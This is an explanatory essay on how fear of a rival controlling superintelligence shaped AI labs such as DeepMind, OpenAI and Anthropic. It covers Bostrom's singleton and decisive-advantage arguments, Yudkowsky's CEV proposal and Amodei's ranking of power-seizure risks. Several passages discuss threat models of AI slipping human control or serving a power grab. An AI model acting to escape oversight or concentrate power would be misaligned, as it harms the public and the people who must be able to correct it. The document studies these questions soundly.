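# Fear of a rival controlling superintelligence as a motive in early AI labs

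## What did people fear would happen if one party controlled superintelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Several organisations that set out to build it exist partly because their founders feared that somebody else would build it first and then control it. The feared rival was sometimes a company, usually Google, sometimes a state, above all China, and sometimes one of three people who have run AI labs: Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk or Sam Altman. The fear appears throughout the founders' emails and the lawsuits that later made some of those emails public. It affected how the founders raised money and whom they allowed to govern their labs.

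The ideas behind the fear came largely from outside the labs, from a mathematician writing in the 1960s and a philosopher writing from the 1990s onwards.

### The vocabulary

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who for years directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, defined a superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997) as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including science, social skills and general wisdom. This definition excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are worse than a single person at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

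AGI is a lower threshold than superintelligence. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) describes human-level machines as having common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of domains, and he expected progress to continue past that level without pausing. The founders' documents mostly use "AGI", even where the worry is about something far more capable.

The reason to expect progress to continue past the human level is the intelligence explosion, an idea Bostrom traces to the mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965, dated 1966 in some catalogues), Good pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine that far surpasses every human at intellectual activities would therefore design better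 machines than humans can, those machines would design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early.

A single owner of such a machine might gain what Bostrom, in his 2014 book, calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. A singleton might follow. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory.

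The word "singleton" is neutral. A world dictatorship would be one, but so would a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine. Bostrom saw attractions in a good singleton, since it could end arms races that separate states cannot end by themselves, but he objected that a singleton raises the stakes. If one state goes bad, others can overtake it, its people can leave, and better-run neighbours offer a model for reform. None of these remedies would work in a bad singleton. A reader of Bostrom could therefore fear one kind of singleton and hope for another, which makes some of the founders' apparent contradictions less strange.

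### Three fears with different remedies

People who worry about "the wrong party" getting superintelligence can mean quite different things.

People may fear that nobody will be able to control the machine. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit founded in 2000 to speed up the development of AI, turned to the risks of AI some years later. It dismissed robot rebellions as science fiction and worried instead that a powerful AI, indifferent to people, might use the scarce resources they need to live for something else. On this view it hardly matters who owns the machine, because any owner, kind or tyrannical, would lose control of it. Researchers would therefore have to learn how to give a machine acceptable goals, and how to correct it, before anyone builds a very capable one.

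People may fear that a superintelligence will perfectly obey the wrong state, company or person. Bostrom wanted to avoid, among other outcomes, a single state, elite group or individual gaining a decisive technological advantage and using it to harm everyone else or seize enormous resources. Technical work on control doesn't reduce this danger and could increase it, since a reliable machine is more useful to a would-be dictator than an unreliable one. The remedies are political. Founders can divide control inside a lab through boards and voting rules, or spread the technology so widely that nobody has a monopoly. Governments can agree on joint control in advance, which Bostrom thought might share the benefits more fairly than leaving them to whoever wins. The worried party can also try to win the race itself, but its victory would reassure only people who trust it.

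Finally, people feared a careless rival, who might have good intentions but finish first by skimping on safety and then lose control of the superintelligence. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) describes a racing dynamic, in which competitors who want to be first may move faster by accepting more existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future. The catastrophe would be the same as with a machine that obeys nobody, but competition would help cause it. Rivals could reduce this danger by slowing down together or sharing their safety methods, or a careful project could get far enough ahead to have time for caution.

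These remedies conflict. Bostrom judged that openness may make it less likely that a small group monopolises the benefits of AI. He also warned that publishing code and research could bring competitors closer together, so that a lab would lose the race if it used a safety method that took extra time or reduced performance. A long lead would give one careful lab time to work on safety, but it would also concentrate power in that lab. People who mainly fear a dictator and people who mainly fear an accident can therefore want opposite policies, even if they agree that the wrong party must not get there first.

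### How a small lead could become permanent

Most technological leads do not last, so people who feared that the wrong party would control superintelligence needed a reason to think this lead would. The usual argument starts from an ordinary head start, and a six-month lead in AI would be ordinary by Cold War standards. In his 2014 book, Bostrom estimated how far the second superpower trailed the first in six military and space technologies of that period. The gap ranged from about one month, for putting a person into space, to about sixty, for missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. For the atomic bomb it was 49 months.

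The advantage of a six-month lead depends on how fast capability grows. If the leader's capability doubles at a steady rate and the rival follows the same path some months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2 raised to the power of (lag ÷ doubling time). A six-month lead is therefore a factor of about 1.4 if capability doubles every year, and 64 if it doubles every month.

The slowest and fastest rates in the table below are there for scale. Bostrom's book cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that the output of an industrial economy doubles every 6.3 years. It adds that another jump in growth on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. Both figures measure economic output, which is at best a loose stand-in for an AI system's capability.

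| Doubling time | Doublings in six months | Factor by which the rival trails |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3 years | 0.08 | 1.06 |
| 1 year | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 1 | 2 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 |
| 1 month | 6 | 64 |
| 2 weeks | 13 | about 8,200 |

In every row, the rival reaches the leader's present level in six months. The rows differ in how much stronger the leader is during that time.

Good's feedback loop makes the gap even less stable, because the doubling time shortens as the machines improve. Bostrom gives an example in which a project needs a year to go from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. It takes nine months to reach the "crossover", the point at which the system itself does more to improve its abilities than outside researchers do, and three more to reach superintelligence. If a rival starts six months later, then when the first project finishes, the rival is still three months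 from the crossover and six months from superintelligence. The first project would therefore be the only one with a superintelligence for six months, even though the two projects had overlapped.

The leader then has to use its lead before losing it. In his paper on singletons, Bostrom wrote that an agency with such a lead could use its superior technology to stop others from catching up, especially in the areas that matter for its security. Better surveillance and what he called mind-control technologies might then prevent any challenge from inside. He thought such a singleton could be stable forever.

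Each link in this chain depends on an assumption, and people have disputed all of them.

The arithmetic assumes steady doubling, but exponential growth in computing has to stop somewhere. Bostrom himself wrote in 1997 that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer power, must fail sooner or later and had little predictive force beyond about fifteen years. A ceiling would help the rival a good deal. If the leader stops improving, the rival reaches the same level six months later and the factor falls from 64 to 1, so the leader must have locked in its position before then. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, observed that before the crossover most of the leader's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar pace. The argument therefore depends mostly on the period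 after the crossover, and nobody had any data about that period.

It also assumes that nobody copies or steals the leader's work. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) sets out, then disputes, the standard objection that capability grows continuously, technology spreads through trade and theft, and the projects behind can combine against the one in front. If spying or published research cuts the lag from six months to one, then at monthly doubling the leader's advantage drops from a factor of 64 to a factor of 2. Bostrom's partial answer was that a follower who falls too far behind may no longer understand what there is to copy, and that AI systems doing the research, unlike human staff, would have no grudges for a competitor to exploit. Kokotajlo described his own reply to the objection as an argument by analogy to historical cases, and at best one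 argument among many. In 2014 the large companies still presented much of their research at conferences, and staff and interns carried ideas from one company to the next, so a long lead looked hard to keep.

The hardest assumption to defend is that capability converts into power. Being 64 times as capable as the nearest rival falls some way short of being stronger than everyone else combined. In the same reading group, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that a project whose productivity rose a thousandfold would still be smaller than the world's militaries. For a project that starts with a billion dollars, a thousandfold gain is worth a trillion. That gain takes ten doublings, so even at one doubling a month, the project would need ten months in which nobody else sped up. Christiano thought others were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to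 start taking theirs and get away with it.

Another member of the group replied that a project need not outproduce the whole world if it can overpower the armies that matter. A third cited the conquests of Mexico and Peru, where a few hundred Spaniards with better weapons brought down empires of millions. Epidemics and large numbers of local allies also helped the Spaniards, which weakens the example. Christiano did accept that a decisive advantage could follow if capability jumps very fast and takes most of the world by surprise.

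Bostrom expected governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to an intelligence explosion. If they succeeded, a company's lead would become a government's. Not every leader presses its advantage, however. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945, but it did not threaten or launch a first strike to keep that monopoly, although Bertrand Russell and others urged it to.

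The argument is therefore that one party could gain permanent control under particular conditions, mainly very fast growth, good secrecy and an unprepared world, which is much weaker than a prediction that one will. But someone who gives those conditions even a modest probability, and who thinks the result could never be undone, has reason to care a great deal about who is ahead.

### The organisations and their founders

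- 2000: the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013.
- 2010: DeepMind, a London company. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it, and Google bought it in 2014.
- 2015: OpenAI, at first a non-profit. Its founders included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever.
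- 2021: Anthropic, which Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues started after leaving OpenAI.
- 2023: xAI, which Musk founded five years after he left OpenAI's board.
- 2024: Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy after leaving OpenAI.

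## Which researchers voiced the fear, and which rejected it?

The Singularity Institute at first had little interest in who would own a superintelligence, because its founder expected the machine to make its own decisions. Fear of a human ruler using AI became prominent later. By 2026 the head of a leading lab had publicly ranked the parties most likely to seize power with AI, placing companies like his own fourth.

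### The Singularity Institute's first plans

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed reaching the Singularity, his term for the creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence, by building a "seed AI". This program would start out less intelligent than a person but redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence gained from each redesign to make the next. He set 2010 as the target date and thought 2005 would be better. He was in a hurry because of nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, which he considered the technology most likely to wipe out humanity. He wanted an AI running before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology, and a rival AI project was not among his reasons for hurrying.

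Yudkowsky wanted something close to what Bostrom called a singleton. He defined the goal as at least one greater-than-human mind "with enough power to prevent catastrophe and take the next step into the future". He assumed that the seed AI would improve itself until it could decide what to do next, which left little for a human owner to control.

Yudkowsky proposed an unusually open project in which volunteers would develop the core software as open source, an industry would grow up around AI tools for programmers, and a non-profit would pay for the first prototype and the final stage. He saw governments mainly as a possible obstacle, and wrote that supporters should oppose attempts to regulate AI development, or evade the rules if opposition failed. He added that some laws might force the project to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. Heads of American labs later wanted to prevent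 China from taking the lead in AI.

Yudkowsky soon dropped the open-source plan. After the Institute opened in July 2000, he added a note saying a private research team would build the seed AI. He attributed the change largely to a better understanding of the problem, which suggested the work might need fewer resources than he had thought. He did not say secrecy would keep the technology away from anyone.

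In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) addressed the danger that a greater-than-human mind might harm people instead of helping them, which the plan had mostly passed over. He set out design features meant to make such a mind benevolent, and examined how an AI's psychology would differ from a person's and how far designers could choose those differences. In 2004 he recalled that at sixteen he had believed he need only build a powerful self-improving machine and "wave it cheerily on its way", and that he was twenty before he admitted this was a mistake.

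### A superintelligence that nobody would need to fight over

By 2004 people were occasionally asking Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) answered that the solar system would fill up with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He argued that a programmer who hasn't learned how to give a machine stable and well-chosen goals will destroy everyone, whatever the programmer's politics. A kindly researcher who trains an AI to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He was more worried about well-meaning university researchers with venture capital, since they would cause the same outcome and were far more likely to build an AI first. He thought talk of terrorists gave people an excuse to go back to arguing about politics.

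The Institute's founder considered the fear of a hostile owner and rejected it as a priority. But he also considered the less likely case in which somebody solves the technical problem. The builder's wishes would then matter enormously, which would give people a reason to fight over who the builder was. He proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) to try to remove that reason.

CEV starts from the difference between what people choose and what they want. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so Yudkowsky would call box B Fred's "volition". A superintelligence running CEV would apply this distinction to all of humanity. It would model people's minds and estimate what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agree.

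Yudkowsky proposed measuring three things about each extrapolated wish. "Spread" is how unpredictable it is, "muddle" is how much it contradicts itself, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain to the person's present self. Agreement would depend on strength and clarity as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something would require less agreement than bringing it about. If human wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt was supposed to fail visibly and safely.

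Before he finished the essay, he came to think that rules requiring compromise could make the programmers' first design too hard to replace. He removed those rules from the starting procedure and treated them as possible features of a later world. The starting procedure, which he called the initial dynamic, was only meant to determine what people would want in its place. They might want another superintelligence, a legislature, a constitution or no AI at all.

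Under this scheme, the winner of the race gets no larger vote than anyone else. Yudkowsky called AI programmers "ordinary shmucks" and gave them no special claim to decide the future. He defended the arrangement with a rule that anyone may tell him what the first superintelligence should do, but he will delete the adviser's own name before reading the advice. An imaginary character called Dennis, for example, thinks he should own the world, but nobody else has a reason to recommend that. The rule therefore leaves only general advice.

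Yudkowsky returned to the al-Qaeda programmers, this time imagining them as careful people who are afraid of ruining the future of Islam by mistake. They ask what they would tell an atheistic American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. He would ignore an instruction to obey the Qur'an, but they might persuade him to distrust his present opinions, work out what he would want if he were wiser, and include the whole world in the calculation. Yudkowsky argued that if this is good advice for an enemy who may be badly wrong without knowing it, the programmers should follow it too. He tried to follow the advice he thought they would give him.

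### Does CEV remove the motive to fight?

The argument is most persuasive to people who were already unlikely to fight for control. Yudkowsky first set aside every project run by someone who wants to rule, and every project too incautious to suspect itself of error. He then asked whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over, and wrote that he didn't know. A would-be dictator has no reason to accept one vote among six billion (the world population Yudkowsky used in 2004) when victory would give him all of them.

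Even the projects that remain have a problem of trust. Suppose two projects both sincerely intend to run CEV, and each values that outcome at 100. Each values both human extinction and a world under the other's private rule at 0. If the first project thinks there is a 10% chance that the second is lying about its intentions, waiting for the second to finish is worth 90. Suppose that by rushing, the first project would certainly win but would add a 5% chance of losing control of the machine. Rushing is then worth 95, so the first project rushes, and the second rushes for the same reason, even though neither wants to rule anybody. They would both hold back only if the extra risk from rushing were larger than the chance of being cheated.

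Yudkowsky thought that determined altruists could always find a way to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of two parties who each gain by betraying the other but would both do better if neither did. That may be true of altruists who can recognise each other. But one project would have to show a suspicious rival what its software was going to do, and the essay leaves out the technical side and doesn't explain how.

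The programmers would also keep some influence. They would choose the first definition of "volition", and Yudkowsky accepted that different reasonable definitions might lead to different futures, each consistent by its own standard. He forbade them to steer a running CEV but let them switch it off before the final decision. If the first version came out badly, he would allow at least three attempts in all. He calculated that this gave them 1.6 bits of influence over the future, about the information in a choice among three options. He also considered a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would approve or reject the predicted outcome, and a rival state would care a good deal about who appointed that person.

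The most serious difficulty is what might happen to minorities. Yudkowsky called it "a real possibility" that 80% of humanity would, after extrapolation, want something cruel and vote to exclude the other 20%. When a correspondent uncomfortable with this asked about inalienable rights, Yudkowsky refused to write any into the starting procedure. He thought that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, and that imposing them would amount to taking over the world. His position is consistent, but any group that expects to be in the 20% has a strong reason to fight over the starting procedure or to build its own machine first.

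There may also be no common wish to find. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the proposal, that human values may not converge and that CEV would be very difficult to build. The same page says that Yudkowsky considered CEV obsolete almost immediately. He did call the text "already obsolete" while he was still revising it, but his complaint was that he had confused a starting procedure with a description of a pleasant world to live in. He still recommended the starting procedure.

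Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) gives people who already want to be fair less reason to build superintelligence first, which helps somewhat if they are the ones building it. It does little when rivals distrust each other, and it doesn't address a rival who wants to rule.

### From the Asilomar principles to a call for prohibition

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, held a conference for AI researchers and lab heads at Asilomar in California. Musk and Hassabis, who ran or funded competing labs, sat on the same panel. The conference produced the institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 statements that more than 5,700 people have since signed. The last principle is that any superintelligence should serve ethical ideals that most people share, and that its developers should build it to benefit everyone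 "rather than one state or organization".

The attendees were a much broader group than Yudkowsky's circle. The Future of Life Institute surveyed them before the meeting, had small groups rework the draft principles during it, and kept only those that at least 90% of participants supported. Two other principles relate to the same fear. One is that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and the other is that the power that comes from controlling advanced AI should improve the civic processes a society depends on, rather than subvert them.

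The last principle may have won such wide agreement because it is about who should benefit from superintelligence and leaves open who should control it. A single company or state could build a superintelligence, run it alone and sincerely claim to be doing so for everyone's benefit. None of the principles names anyone to judge such a claim, and a lab that signs the list takes on no legally enforceable commitment.

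*The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* makes a related objection. People have conflicting interests and disagree about what a healthy society is, so somebody has to interpret the principles. On this view, the drafters left the most worrying decisions to the people whose power was feared. Unless developers disclose what their systems are for and how they work, the public has to trust these "technology elites" to follow the principles and resolve their ambiguities reasonably, and such trust has been a mistake many times before.

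Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist, said on camera that AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships", though he named no dictator. He said this in a series of interviews with the film-maker Tonje Hessen Schei for her documentary *iHuman*. A Lifeboat Foundation post, which reproduces the Guardian's description of a later short film made from the interviews, dates them to between 2016 and 2019. Sutskever also helped write the 2017 email that warned Musk of an "AGI dictatorship".

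Sutskever also had the other two fears from the previous section. He worried that machines with their own goals would probably treat people as people treat animals, whose permission nobody asks before building a road. He also expected an arms race to leave each team less time to make sure that its AGI cared about humans. He imagined the first AGIs as enormous data centres, each using as much electricity as ten million homes. Few organisations could afford one, which makes exclusive control easier to imagine. He proposed that several countries build AGI together, but did not explain how.

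Sutskever was still worried about power in November 2025, when he was running Safe Superintelligence. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the whole problem with AGI is its power, and that it would help if someone could cap the power of the strongest superintelligence, though he did not know how to do that. A cap is one of the few proposals that would limit both a tyrant and a disobedient machine. He also said his company might not follow its plan to go straight to superintelligence, partly because he saw a benefit in letting the public encounter advanced AI along the way.

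Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, began warning the public about such dangers in 2023. Hinton left Google that year so that he could speak freely. One of his early examples was a ruler like Vladimir Putin giving robots the ability to set their own sub-goals, where the danger would come first from the ruler and then perhaps from the robots.

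Hinton treats misuse of AI by rulers and loss of control over AI as separate problems. Speaking in Shanghai in July 2025, he argued that states will not cooperate much on cyberattacks, autonomous weapons or fake videos, because they want to use them against each other. But he expected them to cooperate on keeping control of AI, as the United States and the Soviet Union had cooperated to avoid nuclear war, because no government wants to lose power to a machine. He proposed a network of national institutes that would share methods for making AI benevolent without having to share methods for making it more intelligent. Since each state would keep its own powerful AI, the proposal addresses the fear that a rival will carelessly lose control of its AI better than the fear that a rival will use it to dominate others.

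Bengio has given more attention to the concentration of power. In a 2023 article in the *Journal of Democracy*, he proposed that several secure laboratories, overseen by many countries, should develop defences against dangerous AI, partly so that the work would not feed an arms race. Dividing the work among laboratories would also prevent any single government or director from controlling all of it. In 2025 he launched LawZero, which aims to build AI that predicts and explains but does not pursue goals of its own. He made it a non-profit to protect its work from commercial and government pressure. An AI without goals might be less likely to rebel, but it could still give useful predictions to a dictator, so the political safeguards would still be needed.

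Both men and more than 100,000 other people signed a statement that the Future of Life Institute published in 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The Asilomar principle had allowed development on behalf of humanity. Under the prohibition, nobody has to decide which party can be trusted to develop superintelligence first. But the prohibition would have to bind states and companies that expect to gain by ignoring it, and the statement is too short to explain how.

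### Amodei's ranking

In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, the most detailed account of who might seize power. He pictures powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what would happen if one government or group commanded it. He argues that dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane most people are willing to be, but a ruler with AI could do without them.

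He describes four tools. Swarms of autonomous drones could defeat foreign armies and follow every citizen at home. AI could be used to read a country's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. A personal AI system with years of information about someone could deliver propaganda that he thinks would be far more persuasive than today's social media. An AI adviser could plan how to use the other three.

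Amodei picks out the parties to worry about by their access to AI, their existing political power and their record of repression. He lists them in order of severity:

1. The Chinese Communist Party. China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government and already runs a high-tech surveillance state.
2. Democracies that are competitive in AI. Laws and customs normally stop them from turning their armies and intelligence services on their own people, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around these protections.
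3. Non-democratic countries with large data centres. Most do not develop frontier models, but they could seize data centres that foreign companies have built on their territory.
4. AI companies. They control data centres, train the models, know best how to use them and in some cases reach tens or hundreds of millions of people every day.

He admitted that the fourth entry was "somewhat awkward" for someone in his position. He suggested, as an example, that a company could use its products to brainwash its users. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlighted this passage in its report on the essay, along with a warning that the industry's money and power will tempt leaders to play down the risks.

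Amodei's reasons for putting companies last on his list are open to question. He argues that they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and that much of what they would need to do is illegal or would at least look very suspicious. But he fears AI in the hands of governments because it replaces soldiers, police and officials, which are what a company lacks. The law restrains a company only while the state remains stronger. His order seems right in the short term, since no AI lab has an army, but it is less convincing for the period that concerns him most, when one organisation might be far ahead of the rest. Amodei also has an obvious interest in the order, although if he were trying to protect his company, he would probably have left it off the list.

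To those who would rely on nuclear deterrence, Amodei replies that a powerful AI might find submarines, attack the satellites that detect launches, or influence the people who operate the weapons. A takeover by surveillance and propaganda might also never offer a clear moment to retaliate. Others expect defences to improve along with attacks, but Amodei thinks only a comparably powerful AI could supply such defences. Security would then depend on a balance of power between AI systems, and a state that used each generation of AI to build the next, as in Good's feedback loop, might gain a growing lead over the others.

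Part of his argument holds even if no party gets permanently ahead. Several powers with advanced AI might be unable to conquer one another, while each represses its own population indefinitely. People without powerful AI of their own could find such governments very hard to overthrow. Bostrom's argument about decisive strategic advantage doesn't cover this scenario because it depends on a large and lasting lead.

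Amodei proposes limits on what democratic governments may do with AI, an international taboo on its worst uses, and a coalition of democracies strong enough to contain autocracies. He wants an absolute ban on domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He would allow autonomous weapons, but with great caution, because his main fear is "too small a number of 'fingers on the button'", which could let a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He doubts that ordinary corporate governance is adequate for AI companies, since its purpose is to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud. He suggests that companies might publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware privately, let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, or manipulate public opinion through their products. Outsiders would need to be able to check such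 promises, and he does say that AI companies "should be carefully watched".

### Researchers who doubt that anyone could get so far ahead

LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 prize, rejects the idea that one lab will win. He argued in interviews in 2024 that human-level AI will come through slow progress, rather than in a single event where somebody discovers a secret and switches on a machine. He expects many laboratories to contribute ideas and other groups to be able to reproduce each advance fairly soon, so nobody would have a superintelligence while everyone else had nothing. If someone did use AI for harm, he thinks people with better intentions and more resources could use their own AI to stop them.

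He also thinks the leading labs are working on the wrong kind of system. Large language models learn mainly by predicting text, and LeCun holds that they will not lead to human-level intelligence because they lack an adequate model of the physical world and cannot plan well enough. He left Meta around the end of 2025 to start a company that works on such world models. If he is right, a lead in language models does not put a lab ahead in the race to superintelligence.

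These two arguments may support each other less than they seem to. If everyone is on the wrong path, whoever finds the right one might surprise the others, which would make a long lead possible. LeCun would presumably reply that the right path also has many steps. His claim about many laboratories addresses the fear of one rival gaining control more directly than his claim about language models, which is mostly about which method will work and when.

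Amodei can answer that second claim by pointing to the feedback loop. He wrote in his essay that in two years AI models had gone from barely completing a line of code to writing all or nearly all of the code for some people, including engineers at Anthropic. If AI does an increasing share of AI research, the leader may no longer depend on ideas that everybody shares. But Amodei was reporting partly on his own company, and software that writes most of a lab's code does not necessarily do most of its research. Competitors can also buy or build similar tools. The evidence makes fast feedback more plausible than it was when Bostrom wrote in 2014, but it doesn't show that one lab will pull far ahead of the others.

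LeCun disagreed with Hinton and Bengio about superintelligence, but he was just as suspicious of concentrated power and thought their warnings would help bring it about. In October 2023 he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for regulations that would leave a small number of companies in charge of AI. He was then working for Meta, which gained from the open release of models that he was defending. He has also often argued that a few firms should not control the systems through which people will get most of their information.

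Another dissent accepts that a state might gain a lead but questions the choice of enemy. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* takes up Amodei's remark that the Chinese people are most likely to suffer from their government's use of AI. Authoritarianism describes how a state treats its own population, so anyone assessing the danger to other countries should ask whether the state is aggressive. Amodei can answer that a government that alone controlled a "country of geniuses" could overpower others if it chose to. But that capability would make any sole owner dangerous, including the United States, so it can't explain why he considers China more dangerous than a democracy. For that he relies on China's record and form of government, which are mostly evidence about repression at home.

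### Critics who look at the power companies have already

The remaining critics say that talk of a future ruler draws attention away from those who hold power now. In March 2023, after an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models, the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell and the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major published a reply. They said the letter focused on imagined powerful minds and ignored how companies were already exploiting workers, taking data on a vast scale, filling the information system with synthetic text and images, and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted regulation to force companies to be transparent and to hold them responsible for what their products do.

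The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the technology industry's power, made the argument more directly about AGI in 2025. Its report *Artificial Power* treats AGI as a kind of mythology that helps large firms. If a machine that will solve every problem is about to arrive, objections to a new data centre or a monopoly seem petty, and governments have a reason to help the firms that promise to build it. Fear that the wrong group will build AGI can have the same effect, since it gives the supposedly right group a claim on public money and patience.

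This criticism is strongest on observable facts. Companies own the data centres and the models, and people can worry about that without believing in an intelligence explosion. Amodei himself bases his fourth entry on the reach companies already have. The criticism is weaker as an argument that the larger fear is false, because a firm can profit from a correct prediction, and Yudkowsky worried about superintelligence when there was hardly any money in it.

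Disclosure rules, outside inspection and limits on what executives can do with a company's computing power would help against both present abuses and a future seizure of power. The two concerns conflict, however, over whether a lab that promises to be careful deserves help in getting ahead. Someone who expects a superintelligent dictatorship within a few years may decide that it does. The critics think such help adds to the concentration of power they already object to.

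## How did fear of Google and DeepMind lead to OpenAI?

DeepMind began in 2010 as an attempt to build AGI in one careful laboratory. Five years later, Elon Musk and Sam Altman founded OpenAI largely because they did not want DeepMind's new owner, Google, to build AGI first. Musk also came to suspect Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, of wanting to rule the world. Emails from those years contain good evidence that Musk and Altman feared Google, but much less evidence that Musk's suspicion of Hassabis was justified.

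### DeepMind's plan and its need for money

Hassabis was a chess prodigy who became a video-game designer and then an AI researcher. He met his co-founder Shane Legg at a lecture on AI safety, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby told Mounk in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*. Mallaby spent more than thirty hours interviewing Hassabis for his 2026 biography, *The Infinity Machine*. Its publisher, Penguin Random House, says he also drew on rivals and critics, including the third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, who has since fallen out with Hassabis.

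DeepMind's stated aim was scientific. In an interview for Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Jonathan Levin described the original vision as solving intelligence and then solving everything else, and Hassabis replied that it had broadly gone "unbelievably well, perhaps".

According to Mallaby's account, quoted in a forum post titled *Book review*, Hassabis was never part of the Singularity crowd but shared its assumption that a "singleton" offered the best chance of safe AI. He imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre to work only on producing a safe superintelligence. Mallaby compares this to the Manhattan Project in wartime New Mexico, and to the secret space station where Ender Wiggin, a science-fiction hero with whom Hassabis identifies, prepares to save humanity.

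Mallaby uses "singleton" more narrowly than Bostrom, who means a world order. Hidden Forces, a podcast that interviewed Mallaby, describes his singleton as a single safety-minded lab developing AGI on behalf of all humanity. Such a lab might end up ruling the world if the arguments about decisive strategic advantage are right, but its founders could want to build it without wanting that outcome. This distinction matters for judging what Musk later said about Hassabis.

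The plan was expensive. Peter Thiel invested in DeepMind in 2010 but by late 2012 had declined to invest more, because he found the company too costly and, surprisingly for the time, too mainstream. Hassabis disliked fundraising. He was not enthusiastic about joining Google either, but Google credibly promised enough computing power. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) draws on Mallaby's book to claim that Hassabis already understood in 2014 that the race would go to whoever could afford it.

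Facebook offered more money than Google, but Hassabis turned it down after talking to Mark Zuckerberg, because Zuckerberg did not seem to see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Price was presumably not Hassabis's main concern. Google's purchase became public in January 2014. The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* gives the price as $650 million, of which Hassabis received $136 million, while Fortune (2023) gives $500 million.

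Hassabis also asked Google to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use and to accept an ethics committee separate from its own management, although Mallaby told Executive Functions that Google later "kind of reneged". Hassabis therefore seems to have had his own worries about what a large company might do with AGI, but he sold to Google because he saw no other way to pay for the work.

### Musk tries to keep DeepMind away from Google

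Musk first took the danger of AI seriously because of Hassabis. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, recounts that the two met at a conference in 2012 and that Hassabis then visited Musk's rocket factory. There Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a war or an asteroid destroyed civilisation on Earth. Hassabis told him to add superintelligent machines to his list of threats. Musk decided that Hassabis might be right and soon invested $5 million in DeepMind so that he could monitor it.

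A few weeks later Musk described DeepMind to Larry Page, Google's co-founder and its chief executive at the time. Musk often stayed at Page's house. According to the forum review of Mallaby's biography, Musk's boasting about his investment may have helped prompt Google to buy DeepMind, a purchase he then tried to stop.

Musk heard about Google's plan to buy DeepMind at the end of 2013. He and his friend Luke Nosek, a venture capitalist, tried to raise money for a rival offer. During a party in Los Angeles, they shut themselves in an upstairs closet and talked to Hassabis over Skype for an hour. In Isaacson's account, Musk argued that Larry Page should not control the future of AI.

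Accounts of the offer differ on whether Musk or Google promised DeepMind more independence. The reviewer thinks Hassabis based his decision mainly on access to computing power, and doubts that Musk could have raised enough money without Thiel. The reviewer adds that OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enough as independent companies, so DeepMind could probably have done the same without Google, though it would have been hard.

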